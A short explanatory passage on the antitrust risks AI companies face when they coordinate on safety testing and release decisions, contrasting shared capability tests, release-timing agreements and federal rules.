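The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree on. Agreeing on how to test whether a model can help make a pathogen is ordinary standards work, and a 2004 law reduces the damages a standards body can face if it notifies the government of its activities. Agreeing that nobody will release a model before spring is much riskier. An agreement not to release any model that fails a shared test falls between the two, and it may be what safety most requires. A federal rule imposing the same test would remove most of the risk, because companies would be following the law and wouldn't need an agreement with their rivals.
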